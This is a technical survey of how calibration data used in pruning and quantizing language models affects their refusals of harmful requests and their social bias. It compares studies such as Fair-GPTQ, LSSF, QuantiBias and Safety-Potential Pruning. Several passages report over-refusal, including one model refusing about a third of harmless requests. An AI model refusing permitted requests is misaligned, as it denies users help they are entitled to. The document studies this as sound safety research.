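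Mixtures also did best in a test of general ability. *Beyond Activation Alignment* (2026) mixed Wikipedia text with examples of the target tasks and quantized two models to about 3.5 bits per weight. LLaMA-3 scored highest on school mathematics with an equal mix, and did nearly as well with 75% task examples. Qwen2.5 had its best averages with 25% to 50% task examples. If the same holds for refusals, a mixture should be better than refusals alone, but the best proportions may differ between models.

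The share of safety examples needed may also differ between pruning methods. When Xu and colleagues pruned LLaMA-3.1-8B to 60% sparsity, the gap between the worst and best calibration sets was 18.8 points with SparseGPT and 4.4 with Wanda. On Qwen2.5-7B, the gap between C4 and a balanced mixture was 23.9 points with SparseGPT and 13.9 with Wanda. A share that makes no visible difference with Wanda could therefore still matter with SparseGPT.

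Adding more general text to the calibration set seems to do little for quantized models. *Fractional Power-of-Two Quantization for Efficient and Effective Multiplier-Free LLM Inference* (2026) varied the number of calibration samples fourfold, and the perplexity of a 4-bit Llama-3-8B stayed around 7.6, changing by at most 0.065. *MoBiE* (2026), which reduces expert weights to one bit, found that perplexity changed by less than 1% across calibration set sizes and random draws. Both measured only perplexity, which can stay almost the same while a model stops refusing many harmful requests. Calibration might also require more safety examples than web text samples if only a few tokens in each safety example matter for refusal.

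### The peak at 64 examples

*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* varies the number of safety examples directly, in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Its standard calibration set has 128 photographs of things like guns, knives, blood and alcohol, each with the request "Describe the scene in the image." The model reads every pair twice, once with a safety prompt that tells it to refuse such content and once without. For each input channel j, the software computes

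Sⱼ = ‖xⱼ with the safety prompt‖² − ‖xⱼ without it‖²

and then scores each weight on that channel:

score = |w| × √max(Sⱼ, 0)

The method removes the lowest-scoring weights. Wanda would keep most of the weights on a channel that is always highly active, but this method gives them a score of zero if the safety prompt doesn't make the channel more active. It therefore tends to keep weights on the channels whose activity the safety prompt increases.

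With the safety prompt, the unpruned Qwen2-VL-7B responded safely to 90.6% of harmful requests, averaged over three benchmarks. At 50% sparsity, the model responded safely to 99.2% when pruned with this method and 89.8% when pruned with Wanda. Because the method changes the scoring formula, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration data.

The researchers then varied the size of the calibration set from 2 to 512 examples on the same model. Safety rose until around 64 examples, then gradually declined. Every set contained only safety examples, so the experiment doesn't show what share of safety examples works best.

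The paper suggests that large sets add noise or activate parts of the model that have little to do with safety. This explanation is not very convincing, because drawing more examples from the same collection should make the scores steadier without changing them on average. A lucky draw could also produce a peak. The researchers checked for this by repeating the pruning six times with 128 examples. Those repeats show that chance matters, especially at 50% sparsity, but they can't show that 64 examples are better than 512, which would take several draws at both sizes.

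Another problem is that heavy pruning can make these models look safer by damaging them. In one test, the researchers replaced the safety prompt with an ordinary one, such as "You are a helpful assistant", while computing the scores. These are the results at 50% sparsity, in percent. FigStep and MM-SafetyBench give the share of safe responses to harmful requests, and the last two columns give accuracy on harmless questions about images:

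| Model | Prompt used for scoring | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | TextVQA | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | Ordinary | 100.0 | 94.7 | 47.5 | 51.9 |
| LLaVA-V1.6-Mistral-7B | Safety | 89.2 | 92.0 | 57.5 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Ordinary | 100.0 | 99.8 | 68.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Safety | 100.0 | 99.4 | 81.4 | 65.2 |

With the ordinary prompt, the models scored as well or better on safety but lost more ability. At 20% sparsity, the safety prompt had a real advantage, for example 99.0% against 75.6% for LLaVA on FigStep. A peak in safety at 50% sparsity is therefore hard to interpret without the model's ability scores at each calibration set size.

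### Why LSSF also levels off

Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also found in *LSSF* that 64 safety examples were enough, but they were repairing models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning. They first train a safe chat model on 500 harmful answers and record how its weights change. The reverse of that change is a "safety vector". Adding all of it to a damaged model would restore refusals but also reduce the model's general ability. They therefore run harmful requests and refusals through the safe model, find the main directions in each layer's outputs, and keep only the part of the safety vector that lies along them.

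They tested the number of these requests on a Llama-3.1-8B that they had fine-tuned to classify questions. Before the repair, it refused 4% of harmful requests on AdvBench, 49% on HarmfulQA and 12% on CATQA. These are the percentages afterwards:

| Calibration examples | Classification accuracy | AdvBench refusals | HarmfulQA refusals | CATQA refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54 | 100 | 94 | 93 |
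| 32 | 63 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 64 | 64 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 128 | 64 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 256 | 63 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 512 | 64 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Zhou and colleagues say performance is best with 64 examples, but the results change little beyond 32. Even with 16, the main loss was in classification accuracy.

Both studies probably arrived at 64 by coincidence. LSSF uses its calibration examples only to select directions from a safety vector that came from 500 other examples, so adding more examples changes little once the main directions are covered. LSSF deletes no weights from the model it repairs, whereas Wanda keeps only a limited number, so the weights it keeps for safety text leave fewer for general text. An engineer can't use the 32 or the 64 in these results to decide how many refusals to mix into C4.

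### What each example should contain

An example can be a harmful request alone, with a refusal, or with an instruction to refuse. Researchers have used all three, but no one seems to have compared them using the same compression method. Patel and colleagues recorded activations on harmful prompts alone, while Wei and colleagues counted only the answer's tokens. The *SafeStart* results favour a request followed by the opening of a refusal.

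There is some evidence that including an instruction to refuse in the calibration data can help even when the model is used without that instruction. The vision-language researchers also applied their method to text models and tested them on 2,250 jailbreak prompts without any safety prompt. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave safe responses to 69.6% of the prompts before pruning. At 50% sparsity, it gave safe responses to 91.6% with their method and 75.2% with Wanda. Vicuna-7B only went from 5.4% before pruning to 6.3% with their method. Calibration can preserve or perhaps strengthen a model's existing refusals, but Vicuna rarely refused even before pruning.

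The wording of the safety prompt also affected how safe the pruned model was. Of four prompts compared, the one that listed types of harmful content and gave the exact refusal to use led to the safest model. Also asking for an explanation didn't reliably improve safety, and the best prompt before pruning wasn't always the best afterwards.

Letting the model write its own refusals, as Zhou and colleagues did, seems sensible because compression aims to preserve what the model already does. It also shows which requests the model answers, so an engineer can leave them out. But no experiment compares a model's own refusals with another model's, and self-written text is not automatically better. When Yang and colleagues calibrated on text that the model had generated itself, without choosing it for safety, agreement on unanswerable questions was 81.3%, compared with 82.7% for random real questions.

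Harmless requests that look harmful may be worth including too, each with a helpful answer, so that the calibration data covers cases where the model has to recognise that a dangerous-sounding request is safe. Refusing more often doesn't make a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 uncompressed models and found that a model can refuse harmless prompts while still complying with harmful ones. Nobody seems to have tried harmless requests that look harmful as calibration data. In fine-tuning, *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* compares training on refusals alone with training on a mixture, and the same comparison would be useful for calibration data.

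### Harm categories, languages and formatting

A varied set of requests should activate more of the channels that refusal needs, but the evidence for this is weak. The Safety-Potential Pruning experiments compared calibration on the photographs of dangerous objects with calibration on examples from MM-SafetyBench, and tested both on MM-SafetyBench. Calibrating on the benchmark's own examples gave high safety scores, but they depended heavily on the sparsity and the sample. Scores with the photographs were steadier, which the paper attributes to the photographs' greater variety. It isn't obvious that they are more varied, because they cover six kinds of content and all come with the same request, while MM-SafetyBench covers 13 scenarios.

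Results for separate categories don't show a simple link either. After calibration on the photographs and pruning to 20% sparsity, Qwen2-VL-7B gave safe responses to 76.4% of requests about physical harm and 77.7% of those about privacy violations. The rate was 97.5% for hate speech and 95.1% for economic harm, though photographs of guns and cigarettes have little to do with either. Some categories may have been harder for the original model. Al Hasan and Biswas found that uncompressed models protect disabled people from hostile content much less well than they protect prominent racial and religious groups. Adding examples about disability to a calibration set would at best preserve that weak protection.

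Engineers could instead choose examples by what they activate in the model, as Shihab and colleagues did for general text. Their method improved most on random selection when the calibration set was small, which would suit an engineer with room for only a few dozen safety examples. No one seems to have applied the method to refusals.

Calibration data for a model meant for Arabic speakers should probably include refusals in Arabic, because English text protected other languages less well under heavy expert pruning. The examples should also use the same chat template as in deployment, since some models refuse much less without it.

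### What a large share of safety examples could cost

The only drawback researchers have measured from using refusals as calibration data is lost ability. The average loss with Wanda was small, but it was measured only on a narrow set of tests. Fine-tuning results show that such a set can miss large losses. When Zhou and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on jailbreak data to make it safer, its MMLU score stayed at 69.1, but its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks fell from 68.3 to 20.0 and its score for following instructions fell from 81.7 to 35.0. Calibration is unlikely to do this much damage, because Wanda doesn't train the model on the text, but a study of safety examples should still test hard reasoning and instruction following.

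Evidence of over-refusal comes only from other uses of safety data, such as retraining a pruned model or deleting the weights behind harmful answers. The three safety benchmarks in the Safety-Potential Pruning experiments contain only harmful requests, so they can't measure over-refusal.

Too much safety data can make a fine-tuned model less safe. *GR-SAP* (2026) mixed safety data into mathematics training at ratios from 0 to 0.3. At 0.1, OLMo2's harmful score on a jailbreak test fell from 2.94% to 1.67% with one set of mathematics problems and from 3.02% to 1.38% with another. But as the ratio approached 0.3, Llama-3's harmful score rose from 0.86% to 8.07% with one set and from 0.62% to 4.54% with the other. The paper suggests that large amounts of extra data make the model worse at distinguishing which requests to refuse. The best ratio for fine-tuning may not apply to Wanda or GPTQ.

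A compressed model may overfit to a benchmark's wording even without training. The high but unstable scores after calibration on MM-SafetyBench suggest this, and the AdvBench results of Chhabra and Khalili could also reflect it. An engineer could check for overfitting by taking calibration requests from two or three collections and testing the compressed model on a different one.

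## Does calibration data change bias and stereotypes in compressed models?

Changing the calibration text seems to have little effect on a quantized model's scores on standard bias tests, though the cleanest comparison covers only one model. In *Fair-GPTQ*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2025) quantized that model with ordinary web text and with two collections of stereotyped sentences, and its score on UnQover varied by only 0.7 points. They got bigger improvements by changing what the quantizer minimises, and the choice of text began to matter once they made that change. Calibration text can't fully explain how quantization affects bias, because methods that use no calibration text also change a model's answers about social groups.

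### Bias after ordinary quantization

Early results were mixed. *Beyond Perplexity* (2024) tested pruned and quantized models for bias as well as fluency. Proskurina and colleagues replot its results for a LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, quantized with GPTQ. After quantization, the model more often failed to answer "unknown", by 14.2 points on UnQover questions about Sikhs and 9.4 points on BBQ questions about age. Their plot includes only the categories that changed significantly, so these figures don't describe a typical category.

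A larger study, *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), also had mixed results across the four models it covered, according to Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, summarises it as finding that aggressive quantization slightly increased stereotyping in generated text but reduced toxicity.

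Some of this disagreement may arise because average scores can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues quantized ten chat models in five ways each and compared the 50 compressed models' answers with the originals' on 13 bias tests. Even where the average score hadn't changed significantly, 13 to 14% of answers changed on BBQ and a word-association test, and 21% changed on a test made of multi-turn conversations. Only 11.4% of the average scores changed significantly after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and those changes were about as likely to reduce bias as to increase it.

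The 21% figure is the least reliable of these. The classifier Llama Guard 3 labeled each open-ended answer as biased or unbiased, and on some open-ended tests only 40 to 55% of the changes it flagged were real. BBQ avoids this problem because the model picks from fixed options.

Answers changed mostly where the original model was uncertain. Hua and colleagues measured uncertainty by how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. Its most uncertain answers changed 10 to 20% of the time, and its confident ones changed less than 2% of the time on most tests. This fits Yang and colleagues' argument that quantization first overturns choices between options with similar scores. It also suggests that bias questions the model is uncertain about might make better calibration examples than ones it answers confidently, but Hua and colleagues didn't test this.

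Some groups fared much worse than others. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased BBQ answers fell by 10.3 points for short people and rose by 7 points for men. The most extreme changes were a fall of 14.1 points for short people and a rise of 18.6 points for men. Hua and colleagues introduce these as changes within the same model, but in their detailed results the fall comes from a 14-billion-weight model and the rise from one with half a billion weights.

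The most useful comparison for calibration data is between the methods. The table shows how often a model's average bias score changed significantly:

| Method | Uses calibration text? | Average scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding, 8-bit | No | 2% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | Yes | 9% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | Yes | 11% |
| Plain rounding, 4-bit | No | 12% |
| SmoothQuant with rounding, 4-bit | Yes | 13% |

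Precision affects bias scores far more than whether the compression method uses calibration text. Plain rounding to 4 bits, which uses none, changes the scores about as often as AWQ, which does, so the web text usually used for calibration can't be the main cause. Better text might still reduce these changes, but Hua and colleagues compared methods and did not test different texts.

### Losing the answer "can't tell"

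Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, looked more closely at one kind of answer. They gave three chat models 12,148 ambiguous BBQ questions, where the right answer is always that the text doesn't say. Each model answered every question five times at each of five precisions. They then took the questions on which the 16-bit model had never chosen the stereotype and counted how many drew it at least once after compression:

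| Model | 8-bit | 6-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |

This count can only go up, because it starts from questions to which the uncompressed model gave no stereotyped answers. Asking that model the same questions another five times would probably produce a few stereotyped answers by chance. The 8-bit column is a rough estimate of how many, and it stays below 1%, so chance explains little of the 3-bit result.

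The changes at 3 bits were also consistent across repeated answers to the same question. Phi-3.5-mini gave stereotyped answers to 21.1% of the questions that had started out unbiased, and these made up 19.5% of all its answers to those initially unbiased questions. It must therefore have given the stereotyped answer about nine times in ten on the affected questions.

Whether the models became more prejudiced is harder to say. Rath and Maliakkal report that "unknown" answers fell by 17.4%, which is a relative figure, and that stereotyped answers rose. They conclude that compression returns a model to the stereotypes it absorbed before its safety training. But BBQ has a third option, the person who doesn't fit the stereotype, and subtraction gives its share:

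| Answer | 16-bit | 3-bit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't tell | 76.4% | 63.1% | −13.3 points |
| Person who fits the stereotype | 17.5% | 24.2% | +6.7 points |
| Other person | 6.1% | 12.7% | +6.6 points |

When the models stopped answering "can't tell", they chose each of the two people almost equally often. BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions is the second row minus the third, and it barely changes, from 11.4 to 11.5 points. On average, the models guessed more often when they should have withheld judgement, but they did not lean further towards the stereotype. This average covers three models, so one of them could still have leaned further.

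If compression mainly weakens a model's habit of saying when a text doesn't give enough information to answer a question, useful calibration examples would show a model saying so, and they might not need to mention stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal don't say whether their quantizer used calibration text, so we can't tell from their results whether better text would have helped.

Perplexity was a weak indicator of the damage. For Mistral-7B, it rose by only 10.2% at 3 bits, even though the model gave stereotyped answers to more than a sixth of the questions it had previously answered without bias. At 4 bits, the three increases ranged from 2.8% to 10.5% in the results table, although the abstract puts them all below 3%.

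### Pruned models

Pruning results conflict even more. Rath and Maliakkal, reviewing earlier work that includes *Beyond Perplexity*, say that pruned models write less toxic text but represent some groups worse. The drop in toxicity probably reflects poorer writing in general. They suggest that some groups are harmed because pruning by importance scores tuned to overall performance may remove weights that hold knowledge about minorities.

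Applied to bias, the main hypothesis of this literature is that if the calibration text seldom mentions a group, channels that matter mainly for that group receive low scores and Wanda removes the weights on them. This is plausible, but comparing pruned with unpruned models can't test it. Heavy pruning also makes bias hard to measure. For example, one model in *UniComp* had near-random accuracy on BBQ.

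Calibration text generally affects pruning more than 4-bit quantization, so any benefit from text chosen to reduce bias should be easier to find with pruning methods such as SparseGPT or Wanda. The controlled evidence comes from 4-bit quantization with GPTQ, so the small effects found there are less surprising.

### Changing only the text

Proskurina and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 4 bits with standard GPTQ three times, changing only the calibration text. The three calibration sets were ordinary web pages from C4, sentence pairs from StereoSet, and sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs. In each pair, one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. The UnQover score here is the percentage of questions on which the model correctly chose "unknown". The other two scores are how often the model preferred the stereotype, with 50 as the ideal. The last score covers gender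 and occupations.

| Version | UnQover | CrowS-Pairs | Occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 73.14 | 60.70 | 43.02 |
| GPTQ, C4 | 71.26 | 60.55 | 64.39 |
| GPTQ, StereoSet | 71.71 | 60.15 | 61.54 |
| GPTQ, CrowS-Pairs | 71.99 | 60.94 | 58.12 |

Calibrating on either set of stereotyped pairs gave better UnQover scores than calibrating on C4, but by less than a point. On CrowS-Pairs, the model calibrated on the test's own sentences did worst, but the scores for all three calibration texts were within 0.8 points of one another, which is easily within the sampling error of a test with about 1,500 pairs.

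This makes sense, because GPTQ is designed to reproduce the original model, which prefers the stereotyped sentence in about 61% of pairs. Calibrating on those pairs helps GPTQ preserve that preference along with the rest of the model's behavior. With refusals, preserving the original behavior is useful, because the original model already does what the engineer wants.

The occupation test is the exception. Quantization raised its score from 43 to between 58 and 64, so the model went from leaning against the stereotype to leaning towards it. The change was smallest when the calibration text was CrowS-Pairs and largest when it was C4. The 6.3-point gap between them could be a real effect of the text, but each text was run only once. The test also covers only a few hundred occupations, which gives each score a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the choice of calibration examples adds further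 uncertainty.

### A penalty for treating the pair differently

Since GPTQ preserves whatever bias the original model has, Proskurina and colleagues changed its objective. Their method, Fair-GPTQ, takes two versions of a sentence, such as "She is good at math" and "He is good at math". Let X₀ and X₁ be the activations that reach a layer for each version. The method looks for compressed weights Ŵ that minimise

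‖WX₀ − ŴX₀‖² + ‖WX₁ − ŴX₁‖² + α‖Ŵ(X₀ − X₁)‖²

The first two terms are GPTQ's usual error on the two sentences. The new third term grows with the difference between the compressed layer's outputs for the two sentences. The number α sets the third term's weight, and at α = 0 the method is ordinary GPTQ.

The table H that guides the rounding gains a matching term:

H = 2(X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ) + 2α(X₀ − X₁)(X₀ − X₁)ᵀ

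Channels that respond differently to the two sentences therefore count for more. In GPTQ, the original weights give zero error, so they change only because of rounding. Fair-GPTQ's new term penalizes even the original weights, so the method first edits them, then rounds and corrects them in the usual way.

A constructed example shows the size of this edit. Suppose a layer has two input channels. The first is 1 for both sentences, and the second is +1 for "she" and −1 for "he". With weights of 1 and 0.5, the outputs are 1.5 and 0.5, a gap of 1. Leaving rounding aside, the second weight w that minimises the objective comes from

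2(w − 0.5)² + 4αw²

which is smallest at w = 0.5 / (1 + 2α). With α = 0.1, the setting in the main experiments, the weight falls to 0.42 and the gap to 0.83. With α = 0.5, both halve.

So the method makes the layer less sensitive to gender in general. This helps when gender should be irrelevant, but the same channel may also help the model track whom "she" refers to. Proskurina and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can affect reasoning that legitimately involves social groups.

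They applied Fair-GPTQ to two kinds of weight table in each layer and standard GPTQ to the rest. Both versions used the same StereoSet pairs, so any difference between them comes from the objective:

| Model | UnQover: 16-bit | UnQover: GPTQ | UnQover: Fair-GPTQ | CrowS-Pairs: GPTQ | CrowS-Pairs: Fair-GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 24.85 | 27.61 | 26.70 | 66.61 | 63.92 |
| OPT-6.7B | 34.63 | 32.10 | 36.27 | 67.98 | 67.26 |
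| Qwen3-8B | 66.70 | 70.06 | 77.76 | 60.94 | 58.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 30.06 | 14.03 | 26.66 | 60.64 | 59.69 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 35.58 | 33.30 | 58.89 | 61.66 | 60.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.14 | 71.71 | 73.55 | 60.15 | 59.27 |

Five of the six models chose "unknown" more often on UnQover, and all six moved slightly towards 50 on CrowS-Pairs. General ability declined modestly, with scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense test, falling by 0.3 to 3.4 points compared with GPTQ. Increasing α helped only up to a point. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the UnQover score rose to 75.5 at α = 0.25 but fell to 39.5 at α = 0.5, where the HellaSwag score also dropped by about 5 points.

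Whether compression appeared to increase or reduce Llama's bias depended on the test. After standard GPTQ calibrated on StereoSet, Llama's UnQover score fell by more than half, which suggests more bias. But its accuracy on BBQ rose from 37.8 to 48.6, which suggests less, even though both tests reward "unknown" answers.

UnQover is also weak because "unknown" is always the right answer, so a model that gave it every time would score 100. Fair-GPTQ's gains could therefore partly reflect a general tendency to answer "unknown". BBQ's disambiguated questions, where the context gives the answer, help to check this. For OPT-6.7B, the bias score on these questions fell from 10.9 to 4.2 for nationality and from 5.9 to 1.7 for religion, but rose for disability and race. OPT is an old model that does badly on BBQ, so the same breakdown for the instruction-tuned models would be more informative.

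### When the text does matter

With the new objective, the choice of pairs has a larger effect than it had under GPTQ. These are UnQover scores for the two models that Proskurina and colleagues quantized with more than one set of pairs:

| Model | Calibration pairs | GPTQ | Fair-GPTQ | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | StereoSet | 71.71 | 73.55 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CrowS-Pairs | 71.99 | 79.24 | 7.3 |
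| Mistral-7B-Instruct | StereoSet | 33.30 | 58.89 | 25.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | CrowS-Pairs | 32.03 | 43.45 | 11.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 90% of StereoSet, all of CrowS-Pairs | 29.10 | 48.98 | 19.9 |

Changing the calibration pairs shifts Mistral's score by up to 4 points under GPTQ and 15 under Fair-GPTQ. For Qwen, the shifts are 0.3 and 5.7 points. The shifts are probably larger under Fair-GPTQ because GPTQ uses the pairs only as sample text for preserving the model's outputs, while Fair-GPTQ also uses them to decide which differences to shrink.

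Proskurina and colleagues attribute the better Qwen result to CrowS-Pairs, which has a more varied vocabulary than StereoSet and covers nine kinds of group instead of four. Their Mistral results don't fit this explanation, because StereoSet did much better there and adding all of CrowS-Pairs to most of StereoSet lowered the score. Variety may help some models, but results from two models aren't enough to show that it helps in general.

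The last row averages five runs, each calibrated on a different sample of StereoSet. The standard deviation of the Fair-GPTQ scores was only 0.76 points, so the gain over GPTQ clearly wasn't due to chance in choosing one sample. However, any two of the samples share most of their sentences, and scores from independent samples would probably have varied more.

Some of these experiments also use CrowS-Pairs as both calibration data and a test. Fair-GPTQ improved Qwen's CrowS-Pairs score by 4.7 points when the calibration pairs came from CrowS-Pairs, compared with 0.9 points when they came from StereoSet. Some of the extra improvement is probably specific to the test sentences, because the penalty shrinks the differences between the sentences in exactly those pairs. The UnQover results avoid this overlap because UnQover consists of questions and supplies none of the calibration sentences, although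 it covers some of the same groups.

The sentences have to be properly paired. Proskurina and colleagues also calibrated the small model OPT-1.3B on sentences matched at random, and on sentences completed with words unrelated to the stereotype. Using the unrelated sentences in every layer gave a CrowS-Pairs score of 64.6, close to the original model's 65.5, while proper pairs gave 62.9. Some of the versions with random or unrelated pairs scored between 46 and 50, close to the ideal of 50, but their perplexity was in the thousands, so they were choosing sentences more or less at random. The benefit of proper pairs is uncertain here, since another table gives the properly paired version of OPT-1.3B a score of 59.6 instead of 62.9.

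### Open-ended questions and the judge

Tests with fixed answer options may miss bias that appears when a model writes freely. Ferrara's QuantiBias uses 320 open-ended requests in eight languages, covering 13 kinds of group. In one, a parent moving to the Paris region asks in French which districts a teenager should avoid. A second language model then judges whether the answer endorses a stereotype.

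Ferrara ran these requests on compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B along with more familiar tests. The column headings give the measured average number of bits per weight, because the names of such files understate it. The version sold as "2-bit", for instance, averages 2.8. All results are percentages:

| Measure | 16 bits | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.4 | 97.7 |
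| Harmless requests refused | 33.2 | 33.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| Ambiguous BBQ questions answered correctly | 97.2 | 97.0 | 97.4 | 96.8 |
| Stereotyped open-ended answers, judged by Qwen3-8B | not tested | 4.2 | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Stereotyped open-ended answers, judged by Claude Sonnet-5 | not tested | 23.8 | 26.7 | 26.6 |

Refusals and BBQ scores hold steady down to about one bit per weight, while up to a quarter of the open-ended answers contain a stereotype. Ferrara concludes that a quantized model can pass every standard check and still reach users "measurably more biased". There is strong evidence that this model passes the checks, but the open-ended results don't show that quantization made it more biased, because they have no 16-bit baseline. The original model may have stereotyped just as often.

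The steady BBQ score also contrasts with Rath and Maliakkal's results at 3 bits. Qwen3.6-27B is newer and several times larger than the models they tested, and a low-bit file that keeps sensitive parts at higher precision may do less damage than storing every part at 3 bits. Ferrara raises the less comforting possibility that the model saw BBQ-style questions in training and recognises the format.

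The choice of judge affects these results more than compression does. At 5.2 bits, one judge flagged stereotypes in 4.2% of the answers and the other in 23.8% of the same answers. The trend also depends on the judge, rising under Qwen3-8B and staying roughly flat under Claude Sonnet-5. On a separate set of 160 answers, Claude's verdicts matched a Gemini model's 85% of the time, while Qwen3-8B's were uncorrelated with either. Qwen3-8B also comes from the same family as the model it was judging, and Ferrara treats its trend as provisional.

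Even a strong judge can find a stereotype where there is none. Ferrara had an independent judge grade the 48 cases in which the 5.2-bit model had stayed neutral and Qwen3-8B had found a stereotype in the one-bit model's answer. The judge found no stereotype in ten of them and counted 33 as genuine, but one of those 33 was a speech thanking colleagues from Bolivia and Ecuador for their dedication, which the user had requested.

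Another open-ended test, CEB, gives firmer evidence that heavy compression can increase bias. It shares no requests with QuantiBias and measures how often a model continues a text in a biased way. As compression went from 5.2 to 2.8 bits, the rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0% when Claude Sonnet-5 was the judge and from 3.5% to 21.9% when Qwen3-8B was. Both judges' scores rose, though by different amounts. An experiment on calibration data therefore needs to use the same judge for every version, and preferably the same two, because a difference of a few points between calibration texts could otherwise come from the scoring.

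### Does capability data leave bias unprotected?

Ferrara also suggests that the calibration text explains this pattern. Many quantizers use this text, typically code and chat, to measure how sensitive each weight is, and they give extra precision to the weights that seem most sensitive. In Ferrara's view, such text carries no signal about bias, so the measurement does not single out the weights that keep a model from stereotyping for protection.

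The mathematical version defines how well a calibration text covers a behaviour. Let s record how much each weight affects the model's choice between endorsing a stereotype and declining to. Coverage is then

C = sᵀHs / ‖s‖²

which is high if the weights that matter for this choice are also sensitive on the calibration text. Under an idealised model of the quantizer, Ferrara proves that

variance of the shift in the choice ≥ θ‖s‖² / C

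where θ grows as precision falls. Halving the coverage doubles this lower limit. If the model is right, adding examples that exercise the behaviour would raise C and allow the quantizer to protect it better.

Ferrara never tests the low-coverage explanation by changing the calibration data. The evidence for it is that fluency and coding survive compression while open-ended answers get worse, but most of that worsening disappears on the main test when the independent judge scores the answers. Claude Sonnet-5 also rated the one-bit model the same as the 2.8-bit version, even though the one-bit model stores its main parts at one uniform precision and so has no extra bits to put in the wrong place. This is only a hint against the explanation, because the two models differ in other ways too.

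The paper contains a second explanation, in which calibration text plays no role. Like Yang and colleagues, Ferrara reasons from the gap between the scores of two choices, here declining and endorsing. If the gap is m and rounding typically shifts it by σ, the chance that the model switches is about Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ at 0.5, a gap of 2 gives a chance of about 0.003%, and a gap of 0.5 gives 16%. Refusals could survive because safety training made their gap wide, while the model had no equally firm training against volunteering a stereotype.

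Both explanations predict steady refusals and fragile open-ended answers. To separate them, someone would have to quantize the same model twice to the same number of bits, once with the usual calibration text and once with some of that text replaced by unbiased answers to open-ended questions. The second version should do better if coverage matters, but the two should do about equally well if only the gap matters. The Fair-GPTQ comparison of C4 with StereoSet is close to this test and found almost no difference, but its calibration sentences contained stereotypes rather than examples of a model avoiding them, and its tests used fixed options.

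### Would refusals protect against bias?

Calibrating on refusals may do little to limit bias, because refusing a harmful request is a different behaviour from answering an ambiguous question fairly. An unbiased model answers an ambiguous BBQ question by pointing out that the text doesn't give enough information. The question contains nothing dangerous, so the channels that respond to danger may be no more active on it than on any other text. If so, calibrating on refused requests for malware would protect weights that hardly affect the answer.

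None of the four studies calibrates a model on refusals and then measures bias, so none directly tests whether such calibration affects bias. Ferrara's results show that a compressed model can keep refusing harmful requests and still produce stereotypes. Qwen3.6-27B refused about 98% of harmful requests at every precision, but Claude Sonnet-5 found stereotypes in roughly a quarter of Qwen's open-ended answers.

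Several of Ferrara's requests ask for a stereotype outright, such as a joke built on a cliché about Chinese people or a line of dialogue that reinforces a prejudice about Jews. The 5.2-bit model refused both, and the one-bit model wrote them. These look more like lost refusals than stereotypes produced unprompted, which is how Ferrara counts them. Refusals in the calibration set could plausibly help with such requests, particularly if some of them decline to write demeaning content about a group. They seem much less likely to help the parent asking about Paris, because the bias there lies in how the model describes the districts, and a refusal would be useless.

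The reading questions that Yang and colleagues used as calibration text look like a better match for BBQ's ambiguous questions than refusals do. Like those ambiguous questions, they require a model to judge whether a passage contains the answer, and Rath and Maliakkal's figures suggest that this judgement is what low precision damages. We can only guess whether the benefit that Yang and colleagues found carries over to BBQ, but it would be easy to check by running BBQ on models calibrated with reading questions.

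A calibration set like that should include questions the text does answer. Otherwise it could make the compressed model more likely to answer "can't tell", in the same way that a set made only of refusals might make it more likely to refuse. That change would improve the model's score on a test such as UnQover.

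## Is it better to change the data, the objective, or the model after compression?

For a pruned model, changing the calibration data takes the fewest resources, and in the one experiment that allows a direct comparison, it worked at least as well as repairing the model after pruning. Nobody has made that comparison for quantized models. Retraining a model after quantization produced the largest recovery of refusals, but earlier training had probably caused much of the loss.

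### Strengthening the refusal direction

*Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* tests a data change and a repair on the same pruned models. The repair, Artificially Inducing Refusal Direction (AIRD), edits one layer. It starts from the original model's refusal direction r, which takes 160 harmful and 160 harmless requests to find. It then changes the two weight tables through which that layer adds its results to the model's activations:

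W_new = W + α r rᵀ W

For any input x, the part of the output that lies along r becomes

rᵀW_new x = (1 + α‖r‖²) rᵀW x

and the rest of the output stays the same. The edit therefore amplifies whatever refusal signal the layer already produces. Chhabra and Khalili set α to 0.01 for one table and 0.02 for the other, but the effect also depends on the length of r. With α at 0.02, a vector of length 1 would amplify the signal by 2%, and a vector of length 10 would triple it. An engineer can't simply copy these settings to another model.

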